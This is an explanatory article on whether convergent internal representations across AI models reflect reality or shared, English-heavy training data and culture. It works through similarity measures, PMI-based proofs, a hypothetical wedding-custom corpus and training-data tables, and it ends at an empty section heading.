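# Shared and English-heavy training data as a rival explanation for universal representations in AI models

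## What universal representations are and why shared data is a rival explanation

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes internally for an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Separately trained models often arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Some researchers take this as a sign that the models have learned universal representations, meaning representations whose structure any capable learner would find, whatever language, culture or corpus it learned from.

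Shared training data could also explain why models have similar representations. Most large language models learned from overlapping collections of web text, much of it in English. The people who wrote that text share topics, categories and associations, and they translate each other's books. Two models could represent dogs similarly because both capture what dogs are like, or because both learned from the same people writing about dogs. The similarity would look the same either way, so finding more examples of it among similar models will not show which explanation is right.

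### How to compare two models

Suppose two language models, A and B, each produce one vector for each of the words "dog", "wolf" and "car". The vectors can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because A may use 4,096 numbers and B 2,048, and even at equal length the seventh number in A has no particular relation to the seventh in B. But the distances between words within each model can be compared. If both models place "dog" nearer to "wolf" than to "car", they share that pattern. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described this kind of comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

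Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave this a formal shape. A model is a function $f$ that assigns to each input $x$ a vector $f(x)$, and its kernel is the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Two models are alike to the extent that their kernels are alike. There are several ways to measure this similarity, and they can disagree. Suppose, for example, that models A and B use only two numbers per word, so that each word is a point on a sheet of paper.

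| Word | Place in A | Place in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| cat | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| car | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | truck, wolf | truck, cat | 0.5 |
| truck | (6, 1) | (6, 1) | car, wolf | car, cat | 0.5 |

In both models, "dog" is much closer to "wolf" than to "car". But in model A the closest word to "dog" is "wolf", its wild relative, while in model B it is "cat", another household pet.

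The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's $k$ closest neighbours that the two models have in common. With $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$ for the neighbour lists of item $i$, and $n$ items in all,

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_A(i) \cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

The last column of the table averages 0.8, which is the score for $k = 2$. The score for $k = 1$ is also 0.8, but there the models disagree only on "dog", where one gives "wolf" and the other "cat". If the lists were random, the expected score would be $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for five words and $k = 2$. Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models using ten neighbours among 1,024 items, where chance gives about 0.01. Their scores reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

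Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, near or far. Write $K$ and $L$ for the kernels of the two models, and $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the same tables after subtracting from each entry the average of its row. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\bar K \bar K)\,\mathrm{tr}(\bar L \bar L)}}$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotating a model's vectors nor stretching them all by one factor changes it. For the five words it comes to 0.94. The gap between animals and vehicles is so wide that it swamps the dispute over what belongs next to "dog". Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend towards alignment. They moved to neighbour lists on the ground that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important.

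A Procrustes rotation gives a map from one model to the other along with a measure of fit. Put the positions of the items into the rows of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, with the column averages subtracted, and look for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings them closest together:

$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \|AQ - B\|^2$$

If the singular value decomposition of $A^{\top}B$ is $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the answer is $Q^{*} = UV^{\top}$. Because $Q$ preserves all distances and angles within A, it can remove only differences of orientation. In the example, it can reduce the summed squared distance between the two layouts from 10 to only about 6.8, because the distance between "dog" and "cat" is different in A and B. Huh and colleagues aligned one map of colours with another using the Kabsch–Umeyama algorithm, a related method that also allows shifting and scaling.

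All three measures depend on the test items as well as on the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that a trained model and the data fed into it jointly produce a set of vectors. Any two models that can tell animals from vehicles would have done well on the five words above. Christopher Wolfram, who studies representational similarity at the University of Chicago, told Quanta Magazine that with one test dataset, nobody knows how the result would carry over to a "weirder" one.

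### How the claim grew

The idea that networks converge is older than large language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture, a variant of AlexNet, on the same set of images, ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random starting values, and all four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then correlated each unit of one network with every unit of another over the validation images and picked each unit's best match. In the first layer, the correlations between matched units ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Some features appeared in every network, while others had no counterpart in another network.

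They also found that groups of units in two networks tended to span the same low-dimensional subspace, even though the individual units differed. This is a good reason to compare whole spaces, up to a rotation, instead of looking for matching neurons. But the experiment is weak evidence of universality. Because the images and architecture were held fixed, it could only rule out that the features were an accident of the initial weights, and for some features it could not rule out even that.

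In *Zoom In*, an essay on interpretability (the study of what the parts of a network compute), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the claim much broader: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, ideally one that responds to some nameable property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for the border between fine and coarse patterns, in four vision architectures. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

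They labelled the claim speculative and the evidence "anecdotal". They also pointed out that a high correlation between two units does not prove that they are the same feature, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures. If universality held in the strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time. Their best cases were low-level features such as curves, which hardly anybody would expect to depend on culture and which are far removed from concepts such as "pet" or "justice".

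The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by AI alignment researchers, starts from physics rather than neural networks. Most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. For example, a gear's effect on the rest of a machine depends on its angle of rotation and hardly at all on the positions of its atoms. According to the hypothesis, most systems can be summarized this compactly, the summaries match the concepts people use, and a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. If it is true, people could largely understand an AI system's concepts, which is why alignment researchers are interested in it.

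*Natural Latents* (2025) supplies mathematics for part of this. A latent is an unobserved variable that a learner introduces to account for what it observes. A natural latent mediates between the observed parts, meaning that once it is known, the parts carry no more information about each other. It is also redundant, meaning that separate parts each suffice to recover it. The paper shows that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent's latents translate into the terms of another agent with different internal concepts. The theorem does not establish which human concepts qualify. It also does not rule out the rival explanation, because a language model observes text. A habit common to all English writers could mediate between documents, and be recoverable from any of them, just as well as a fact about wolves.

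The most ambitious version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. They propose that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and models recover the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues connect the idea to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth.

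The hypothesis combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way, which Bansal and colleagues named the Anna Karenina scenario in 2021, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that the representation they converge on reflects the reality behind the data. Similarity scores bear directly on the first claim, but the second also needs an argument about where the similarity comes from. Huh and colleagues offer one, with a proof for an idealised world in which every observation preserves all the information about the event that produced it.

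Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He pointed out that the test items were captioned Wikipedia pictures, whose image and text contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see does not translate into words. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests a more modest reading in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, with no claim about ultimate reality. It also discusses an "Aristotelian" alternative from Gröger and colleagues (2026), who hold that the agreement left after a stricter analysis is local and tied to tasks.

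### Three meanings of "universal"

Much of the disagreement arises because "universal" has several meanings. It can mean stable across training runs, so that the same structure appears when training is repeated with different random numbers. It can mean stable across languages and cultures, so that a model trained on Japanese text would develop the same structure as one trained on English text. Or it can mean that distances inside the model correspond to real similarities among things.

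None of these guarantees the next. Ten networks trained on English novels would probably all place "black" close to "mourning", but that association varies between cultures, since mourners in parts of Asia wear white. An association can also be stable across cultures without being true. Speakers of a great many languages describe the sun as rising, so a model of any of those languages would learn to group it with things that move upwards. Nor does being true make a grouping stable. Dogs can be accurately grouped with wolves by ancestry or with cats as household animals, and a learner could end up with either grouping.

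*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that embeddings (representations in vector form) of different languages and other kinds of data share a structure. It separates this from three further claims that it does not defend: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it captures the fundamental level of reality. The paper also observes that the explanations Huh and colleagues give, such as that bigger models are more likely to find a common solution, explain why shared structure might increase but not why it exists at all. Shared human input is one possible explanation for its existence.

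A universal representation, as defined at the outset, must be stable across languages and cultures as well as across training runs. Such a representation could still be false, although its stability across very different learners would be some evidence that it is true.

### Culture between the world and the text

In the picture that Huh and colleagues draw, a real world gives rise to images and to text, and models learn from one or the other. Text can also arise by way of an image, as a caption does. The rival explanation inserts a stage of its own:

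```
                            +--> text A --> model A
world --> human practices --|
                            +--> text B --> model B
```

Human practices include what people do with things, how they sort and name them, and which ones they think are worth writing about. The world shapes these practices. For example, people can tame dogs but not sharks. Practices in turn determine what goes into text. English writers put "dog" near "walk" and "vet" far more often than near "tapeworm", regardless of how common tapeworms are in dogs. A model trained on text has access only to the text, not to the practices or the world that shaped it.

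Agreement between model A and model B can therefore come from the world, from human practices, or from the text itself. Practices are the source if people with other habits, living in the same world, would have written text that didn't lead to the agreement. The text can be the source if A and B learned from some of the same documents and picked up the same accidental patterns. You can't tell from the vectors which source produced the agreement. Huh and colleagues list a related limitation, which they call sociological bias. AI researchers often aim to build systems that mimic human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. That limitation concerns the people who build the models, and the diagram adds the far larger number of people who wrote the training data.

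### Four things two models can share

The most obvious way for two models to share data is to train on the same documents. Document overlap is the proportion of training documents they have in common, and when it is high, the models may agree only because both fitted the oddities of one collection. Quanta Magazine explains that stronger models trained on the same data might resemble each other because they are better at grasping the dataset's quirks. By this reasoning, agreement between models trained on different datasets is more compelling, and agreement between text models and image models is more compelling still.

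Models can share a language even if they have no training documents in common. In English, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and every model of English has to handle both meanings. In German, "Bank" can mean a financial institution or a bench, but not the side of a river.

Cultural input is what corpora share because the same people, or people in contact with each other, produced them. It covers topics, associations, categories and translated text. An English and a Japanese corpus may share no sentences, but both will contain the Bible, detective stories and reports of the same football matches.

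Lastly, two models can share an architecture and a training objective. Nearly all current language models are transformers trained to predict text, and several results from 2026 show how much similarity this can produce. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a mean CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models with random weights, and 0.612 between trained ones. One likely reason for the high untrained score is that these networks preserve much of the similarity in their inputs, so sentences that share many words get similar representations. The paper concludes that the convergence left after training is a residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics. The two numbers show that a high CKA doesn't prove learning, but they don't establish that conclusion, because training may have replaced the original similarity with a different kind that accounts for the trained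 models' 0.612.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that process text from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder sees a whole passage at once. The three had higher CKA with each other than any of them had with FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted CKA better than the training organisation or the source of the data did. However, the nearest-neighbour score did not separate FLAN-T5 from the other three, and the paper notes that architecture tends to correlate with particular data and tasks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied prediction in five simulated control tasks and found that the representations of models built on vision transformers converged, while those of a model built on a ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained different. Researchers therefore need to account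 for architecture before they attribute agreement between models to the world or to culture.

Common comparisons remove some of these shared factors and leave others in place:

| Comparison | Documents | Language | Cultural input | Architecture and objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two training runs on one corpus | same | same | same | same |
| Two English models with separate documents | different | same | largely the same | often the same |
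| An English-only and a Japanese-only model | different, translations aside | different | partly shared | often the same |
| A language model and a model of photographs | different | only one has any | partly shared | different objective, often similar architecture |

The column for cultural input never reads "different". Even photographs come from people who decided what was worth pointing a camera at.

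### When culture carries the world

An agreement between models can reflect both the world and culture, because the world shapes culture. People have words for dogs because dogs breed with dogs and behave like dogs, and a model that learns this from human text has learned something about dogs. A model trained only on text has no other way to learn about the world, so proof that an agreement came through human writing does not rule out the world as its source. A more useful test is whether the agreement would survive if the world stayed the same but the people were different.

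In the five-word example, the distance between "dog" and "car" would surely survive. The closeness of "dog" and "wolf" probably would too, at least among people who know wolves, since the two animals look and move alike. The closeness of "dog" and "cat" is more doubtful. It rests partly on both being furry, four-legged animals and partly on the custom of keeping both indoors, and a society that used dogs for hauling and kept no cats indoors might write about them quite differently. A single score averaged over a thousand items will hide these differences between pairs of words.

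Comparing models trained on writing from different cultures is an imperfect test of universality. English and French writers have been in contact for a thousand years, so agreement between an English and a French model is weak evidence. Different cultures also live in different places. A Finnish corpus and one from a Pacific island will describe snow differently because of the weather, so disagreement between models doesn't prove cultural influence either. People in all cultures also have human bodies. Orange looks close to red to people nearly everywhere, partly because of how human eyes work. Models trained on text from every human culture could agree on this while a learner with other senses did not, and a fully universal representation would have to include that learner.

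The two explanations make different predictions about models trained on different data. If the world produces the agreement, it should hold up reasonably well as two models' corpora have fewer documents in common, then no common language, then come from cultures with less and less contact, as long as they still describe the same things. If shared culture produces it, agreement should fall along the way, and representations of "mourning" should diverge well before those of "wolf". Both explanations predict high agreement among models trained on much the same web text.

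## What the mathematics of convergence implies about training text

Huh and colleagues' proof for their idealised world includes a formula for the representation that certain learners must end up with. The formula describes a statistic of the training data, which reflects the world only under a further assumption that is doubtful for text.

### From pairs of observations to PMI

Huh and colleagues idealise the world as a sequence of discrete events, $z_1, \dots, z_T$, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. A learner receives only observations of the events, such as pixels or words. Huh and colleagues consider a contrastive learner, which trains by distinguishing positive pairs (two observations that occurred close together in time) from negative pairs (two observations picked independently from anywhere in the sequence).

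Write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that a positive pair consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ for how common each observation is overall. If a fraction $q$ of the training pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is positive:

$$\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{neg}\mid a,b)} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The logarithm of the last fraction is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is zero when the two occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. The learner has to express its estimate of the log odds as an inner product of two vectors, so at the optimum

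$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair. Inner products determine a set of vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Two learners with the same PMI table therefore reach the same representation, whatever random values they started from.

Vectors with exactly these inner products do not always exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they exist if the world is smooth enough, but this condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which excludes most of what a model should learn. They expect that the condition can be relaxed, and an approximate match would be enough for their purposes.

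A larger difference between this learner and actual language models is that language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that the optimum for next-token prediction fixes a model's vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two language models could make identical predictions while one places "dog" nearer to "wolf" and the other nearer to "cat". They would still share the same next-token probabilities, which are again a statistic of the training text.

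### Where the world enters

So far the result concerns only observations. To get from observations to events, Huh and colleagues assume that every observation function is deterministic and one-to-one (bijective). Each event produces exactly one observation, and each observation comes from exactly one event. Turning events into observations then only relabels them, and all the probabilities stay the same:

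$$\mathrm{PMI}(x_a, x_b) = \mathrm{PMI}(z_a, z_b)$$

The same holds for any other one-to-one kind of observation. A learner that sees only photographs and a learner that sees only text would therefore have the same table of similarities as each other and as the events themselves.

Writers break this assumption in several ways. The frequencies in text differ from those in the world, as with dogs and tapeworms. A single sentence, such as "A dog runs on a beach", can describe many different scenes. Novelists describe events that never happened. In all these cases the learner still ends up with PMI, but it is the PMI of descriptions rather than of events in the world.

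Huh and colleagues suggest that when observations lose information, the information that two kinds of input share might cap their alignment, and they leave open whether the cap matters in practice. In their own test, denser captions aligned better with images, which suggests that the cap has some effect. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports lower alignment scores when many texts can match many images, though it attributes this drop to a measurement that mixes real disagreement with the many-to-many structure of the data. All of this concerns lost information, but a corpus that described each event perfectly could still mislead a learner by covering some kinds of event far more often than others.

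According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that all observations come from one underlying space and that learning inverts the process that produced them.

The assumption of a one-to-one mapping becomes true by definition if each window of text counts as an event. Huh and colleagues permit this, since they allow an event to be "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". But the "reality" that the learner recovers would then be the distribution of text. For the proof to apply to weddings or wolves, events have to be things that happen outside the corpus.

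### A mix of two wedding customs

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 windows of text, "wedding" occurs in 1,000 windows, and "white" and "red" occur in 10,000 each. By chance, "wedding" would share a window with each color word 1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 times on average.

Corpus A comes from a place where brides wear white. Per million windows, it has 100 with both "wedding" and "white" and 10 with both "wedding" and "red". If chance alone would produce 10 of each, the PMI is ln(100/10) = 2.30 for white and ln(10/10) = 0 for red. Corpus B comes from a place where brides wear red, and its numbers are reversed. A mix of 90% A and 10% B has 91 "wedding" windows with "white" and 19 with "red" per million, so the PMI is 2.21 for white and 0.64 for red.

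| Share of corpus A in the mix | PMI of "wedding" and "white" | PMI of "wedding" and "red" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.30 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.21 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 2.21 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.30 |

Suppose two companies train models on separate samples of the 90% mix, with no documents in common. Both models will arrive at PMI values of about 2.21 and 0.64, and more data will bring them closer together. In a million windows, the 19 joint occurrences with red vary by about 4 from sample to sample, which shifts the PMI by roughly 0.2. In a hundred million windows, the shift is only about 0.02. Agreement rises with scale, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but the models are converging on values set by the proportions of the corpus. If half the world's weddings followed each custom, a corpus that covered both equally would give 1.70 for both colours, and no amount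 of text from the 90% mix would move the models there.

Unlike a table of word pairs, a real language model can learn that "wedding" goes with "red" in texts about one place and with "white" in texts about another, and both associations would be accurate. The mix of training text would still determine the model's default association when a text gives no hint of the place. Researchers have found some evidence of this effect, measuring shifts in a model's English concepts after adding a second language to its training text.

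### A theorem without PMI

Balestriero and LeCun prove a related result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph or two crops of it, while a second term in the objective keeps the vectors from all becoming identical. The designer chooses which inputs count as views. A text model and an image model learn the same representation up to a rotation if their views link the same states of the world equally often, each observation identifies its state, and the best solution is unique up to rotation.

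If the views link different states, Balestriero and LeCun can still limit the disagreement for one type of JEPA. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two models' vectors is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2 \rVert_F$$

Here $K_1$ and $K_2$ are tables of how often each model's views link any two states, adjusted for how common the states are. The norm is the square root of the summed squared differences between the tables. $\delta$ is the gap between the last eigenvalue of $K_2$ that the model has room for and the next one. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the error never exceeded 18% of the full bound.

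The bound depends on how much the two tables differ, not on how accurate either one is. Two models whose views came from the same skewed source would have identical tables, so they would agree exactly and both be skewed. Balestriero and LeCun also show that a model's table depends on its data as well as its views, unless the views are separate observations of the same scene.

Next-token prediction resembles a JEPA whose two views are a passage and its continuation in the same document, so it relates texts through shared wording as well as through what they describe. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with small text encoders trained on captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five captions each. By their measure, the scene explained 0.80 of the variation along the encoder's 32 leading directions when the two views were different captions of one photograph, but 0.61 with next-token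 prediction. More of the next-token representation reflected the wording of the particular caption. They suggest that this is why language models align with vision models only partly and mostly through scale, though they apply their theory to next-token prediction only as a heuristic.

However, pairing captions would not remove the influence of shared culture. The theory treats wording as a "nuisance" that varies independently of the scene, but cultural habits are tied to the scene and common to many writers. If everyone who captions a wedding photograph mentions the dress and ignores the registrar, any two captions will share that emphasis, and the model will learn it as though it were part of the scene.

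### Three pressures towards a single solution

The proofs describe perfectly trained models. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that would bring real networks close to the same solution: many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer solutions available. Huh and colleagues add that with more data, a model that does well on its dataset will also do better on "reality". But a larger sample only brings a model closer to the source of the sample, which for web text is what people put online. Some of the model's tasks do depend on the physical world. For example, continuing a table of tides requires something equivalent to the motion of the moon, which human customs don't affect. Other tasks depend on custom, such as continuing a description of a wedding, which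 requires the customs of whoever wrote it. There is also some evidence that competence doesn't drive the agreement between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

According to the capacity argument, a larger model is more likely to find an optimal representation, if one exists. The training objective and the data define that optimum, so the argument does not settle whether larger models converge on the world or on the corpus. A larger model trained on the wedding mix would come closer to 0.64. It might also be better at using context to tell the two customs apart, which would bring it closer to the world.

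Researchers dispute whether agreement between models grows with capacity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue that some similarity scores rise simply because models get wider and deeper. After they correct for this, the overlap of nearest neighbours still grows with model size, but the growth in CKA mostly disappears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the growth in CKA can disappear because of how the correction handles the best score over many layers, so it remains an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

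Huh and colleagues also expect deep networks to tend towards simple fits to the data, and larger networks to do so more strongly. They connect this to the view that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But a simple fit to text can describe the world poorly. "Brides wear white" is simpler than a rule that varies by region, and in the 90% mix it would seldom be wrong. A tendency towards simple fits could therefore favour the majority's custom.

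What counts as simple also depends on the concepts a learner starts with. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* recalls a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then, and "bleen" if the colours are swapped. "Grue" looks contrived to us, but a learner that started with "grue" and "bleen" would need a two-part definition for "green". The same concepts may be simple for networks with the same architecture, and their representations may agree for that reason.

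### What diverse data would have to mean

Huh and colleagues' best reply is that sufficiently diverse data leaves few solutions, because each new source of text rules out some representations that worked for the earlier ones. They imagine training on "the entire internet and all offline scientific measurements" and expect very few solutions to fit all of it. Identifiability theory is the mathematical study of when data leaves only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as a rotation. *Position: An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self Supervised Learning Research* argues that this theory can account for Platonic convergence in some settings, but concedes that its current form can't explain why self-supervised learning works so well in practice.

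Huh and colleagues' prediction of fewer hallucinations depends on "a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements", and they admit that future training data may fall short. They make a weaker claim about social bias, expecting larger models to reflect the biases of their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, which is what happens in the wedding example.

More diverse subject matter would not be enough. Another billion pages by corpus A's writers, on every topic, would leave the PMI of "wedding" and "red" at 0. The data would have to include descriptions of the same things by people with different practices, so that a learner could tell which patterns depend on the writer. It would also have to include records that don't depend on what writers find interesting, such as continuous instrument readings.

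Even then, somebody has to decide what to count. A wedding with 500 guests could be one event or 500. Thunder follows lightning within seconds, while harvest follows sowing by months, so a learner that only pairs events less than a minute apart would link lightning with thunder but miss the link between sowing and harvest. In the idealised world, all learners start with the same list of events and the same time window. Learners that differ in either could reach different tables from the same world without making a mistake.

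### The relational reading

Phillip Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. The derivation gives some support to both views. Learners fitted to the same statistics unsurprisingly end up alike, but their similarity does not show that those statistics match those of reality.

*Reality and Practice* makes this argument in detail. It accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels to measure it, but argues that kernels only record how representations relate to each other, and that the proof ends with a co-occurrence statistic of whatever process generated the data. The mathematics does not require Plato's ideal reality. The paper offers an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which categories are useful compressions held together by overlapping resemblances, and human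 practice, under physical constraints, connects language with vision. Because practices change, the structure that models converge on would reflect one period. For example, if brides in the place that produced corpus A started wearing red, new models would converge on a different number.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* also rejects the inference from convergence to reality, and its best example is the dragon. "Dragon" should sit near "serpent" and "monster" in an English model, and its Portuguese equivalent should sit near "serpente" and "monstro" in a Portuguese one. Dragons don't exist, so the agreement must have come from people. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not measure it, but it is hard to see how a one-to-one mapping from real events could account for it. The paper attributes the shared patterns to how people experience the world, and proposes cross-cultural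 comparisons to test how far they depend on human biology, history or culture.

Correlation alone also can't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to make this point. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog also correlates with the light the dog reflects and the pattern on the retina, and a horse in bad light sometimes triggers it. Something other than correlation has to make it a representation of dogs. Similarly, a language model's vector for "wedding" correlates both with weddings and with how people write about them. The paper recommends settling such questions by studying what the vectors do when a model performs a task.

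These papers show that the Platonic conclusion does not follow from the proof, but they don't show that it is false. *Representing Beauty* (2025) gives a realist reply to the objection about shared datasets, pointing out that neural networks also align with human brains, which never trained on those datasets. The reply is weaker against the objection about shared culture, because human brains produced the training text.

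The disagreement does lead to different predictions about the cases where models fail to agree. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) propose that systems align to the extent that they share constraints, including their senses, goals and data. An organism's "umwelt" is the part of the world that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red, and this suits them. If all good systems were converging on one best representation, the remaining differences should look like noise or incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues instead expect systematic differences that suit each system's circumstances. They draw most of their evidence from animals and human perception, and they accept that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid object blocking the way. The corresponding prediction for language models in the wedding example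 is that a model trained only on corpus A and one trained only on corpus B should disagree about "red" by 2.30, in a direction that anyone familiar with the two customs could have predicted, and that further training on the same corpora should not close the gap.

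## Agreement among publicly released models

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from models that companies and universities had already released. Researchers download several of them, feed them the same inputs and compare the vectors they produce. This is far cheaper than training dozens of models, but the researchers can't choose the training data.

### How much training text the models share

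The most common source of training data is Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages that a non-profit of the same name has been collecting since 2008. By its own count, English was the main language of 40% to 50% of the pages in its crawls from 2023 to 2025, and no other language reached 10%. Most language models learned from data with an even higher share of English, because their developers kept only the English pages or added English books and papers. The figures below come from the developers' reports.

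| Model | Known sources | English share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 60% Common Crawl, 3% Wikipedia, the rest books and other web pages | 93% of words |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 82% from Common Crawl, 4.5% Wikipedia | no figure, but mostly English |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | no list | about 90% |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | no list | no figure, but only 8% of tokens are multilingual text |
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets that includes Common Crawl pages and Wikipedia | about 97% |
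| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | ROOTS, a corpus in 46 languages, 38% of it from Common Crawl | about 30% |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | about 95% Common Crawl | nearly all |

These percentages don't measure how many documents the training sets share. Two developers can both start from Common Crawl and end up with few pages in common if they use different monthly crawls and filters. Some training sets certainly do overlap, though. OpenLLaMA's developers trained it on RedPajama, a public attempt to reproduce LLaMA's training data, and EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same documents in the same order.

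For many other models, nobody outside the company can tell what the training data contained. OpenAI did not disclose in its GPT-4 report how it built the dataset, and Mistral AI's paper on Mistral 7B does not describe the training data. Google names only broad types of data for Gemma, such as web documents, code and mathematics. Alibaba gives the size of Qwen3's training set, 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but does not list the sources. Comparisons of released models rely heavily on these families. Of the 14 language models at the core of *Convergence Without Understanding*, only OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 have largely public training data.

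Developers also train models on text generated by other models. Microsoft trained Phi-3 partly on generated text. Hugging Face trained its SmolLM models partly on Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook passages and stories generated by Mistral AI's Mixtral, and Alibaba used its Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3. A related practice is distillation, which trains a small model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one. Meta used it for the small Llama 3.2 models, and Google used it for the smaller Gemma 2 models.

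Training on generated text can make two models alike even if their developers collected entirely different web pages. A model trained on the 90% wedding mix would write about weddings in roughly the same proportions as its training text. A second model trained on that output would pick up the weak link between "wedding" and "red" without seeing the original documents.

### Vision models of many kinds

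The largest comparison in Huh and colleagues' paper covers 78 vision models. They tested how well each model's features carried over to the new tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark and grouped the models by their average result. They then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score between the models within each group, using photographs from Places-365. Models that did well on the benchmark agreed with one another more than models that did badly. Huh and colleagues summarised this as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way," again adapting Tolstoy.

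The models' training data varied considerably. Seventeen were vision transformers trained on large photograph collections, such as ImageNet-21k, or on captioned web images. Sixty were smaller convolutional networks, each trained on a single image collection. A few of these collections, like ImageNet and Places-365, consisted of ordinary photographs, but many consisted of synthetic images such as computer-generated noise and textures. The last model was untrained.

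This variety makes the result harder to interpret. A network trained only on noise will do badly on photographs, and nothing in its training would lead it to represent them the way other networks do. The strong models mostly learned from photographs, often from overlapping collections. The pattern could therefore appear even if competence itself did not make models' representations more alike. It also fits the idea that models of the same world converge, although people chose which parts of that world to photograph.

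In a 2015 experiment that Huh and colleagues discuss, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet to the later layers of a network trained on Places-365. A small learned layer between them translated the first network's vectors for the second. The combined network still performed well, so the two must have represented images in compatible ways despite learning from different collections. The early layers, which detect things like edges, were easier to exchange than the later ones.

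### Matching features across language models

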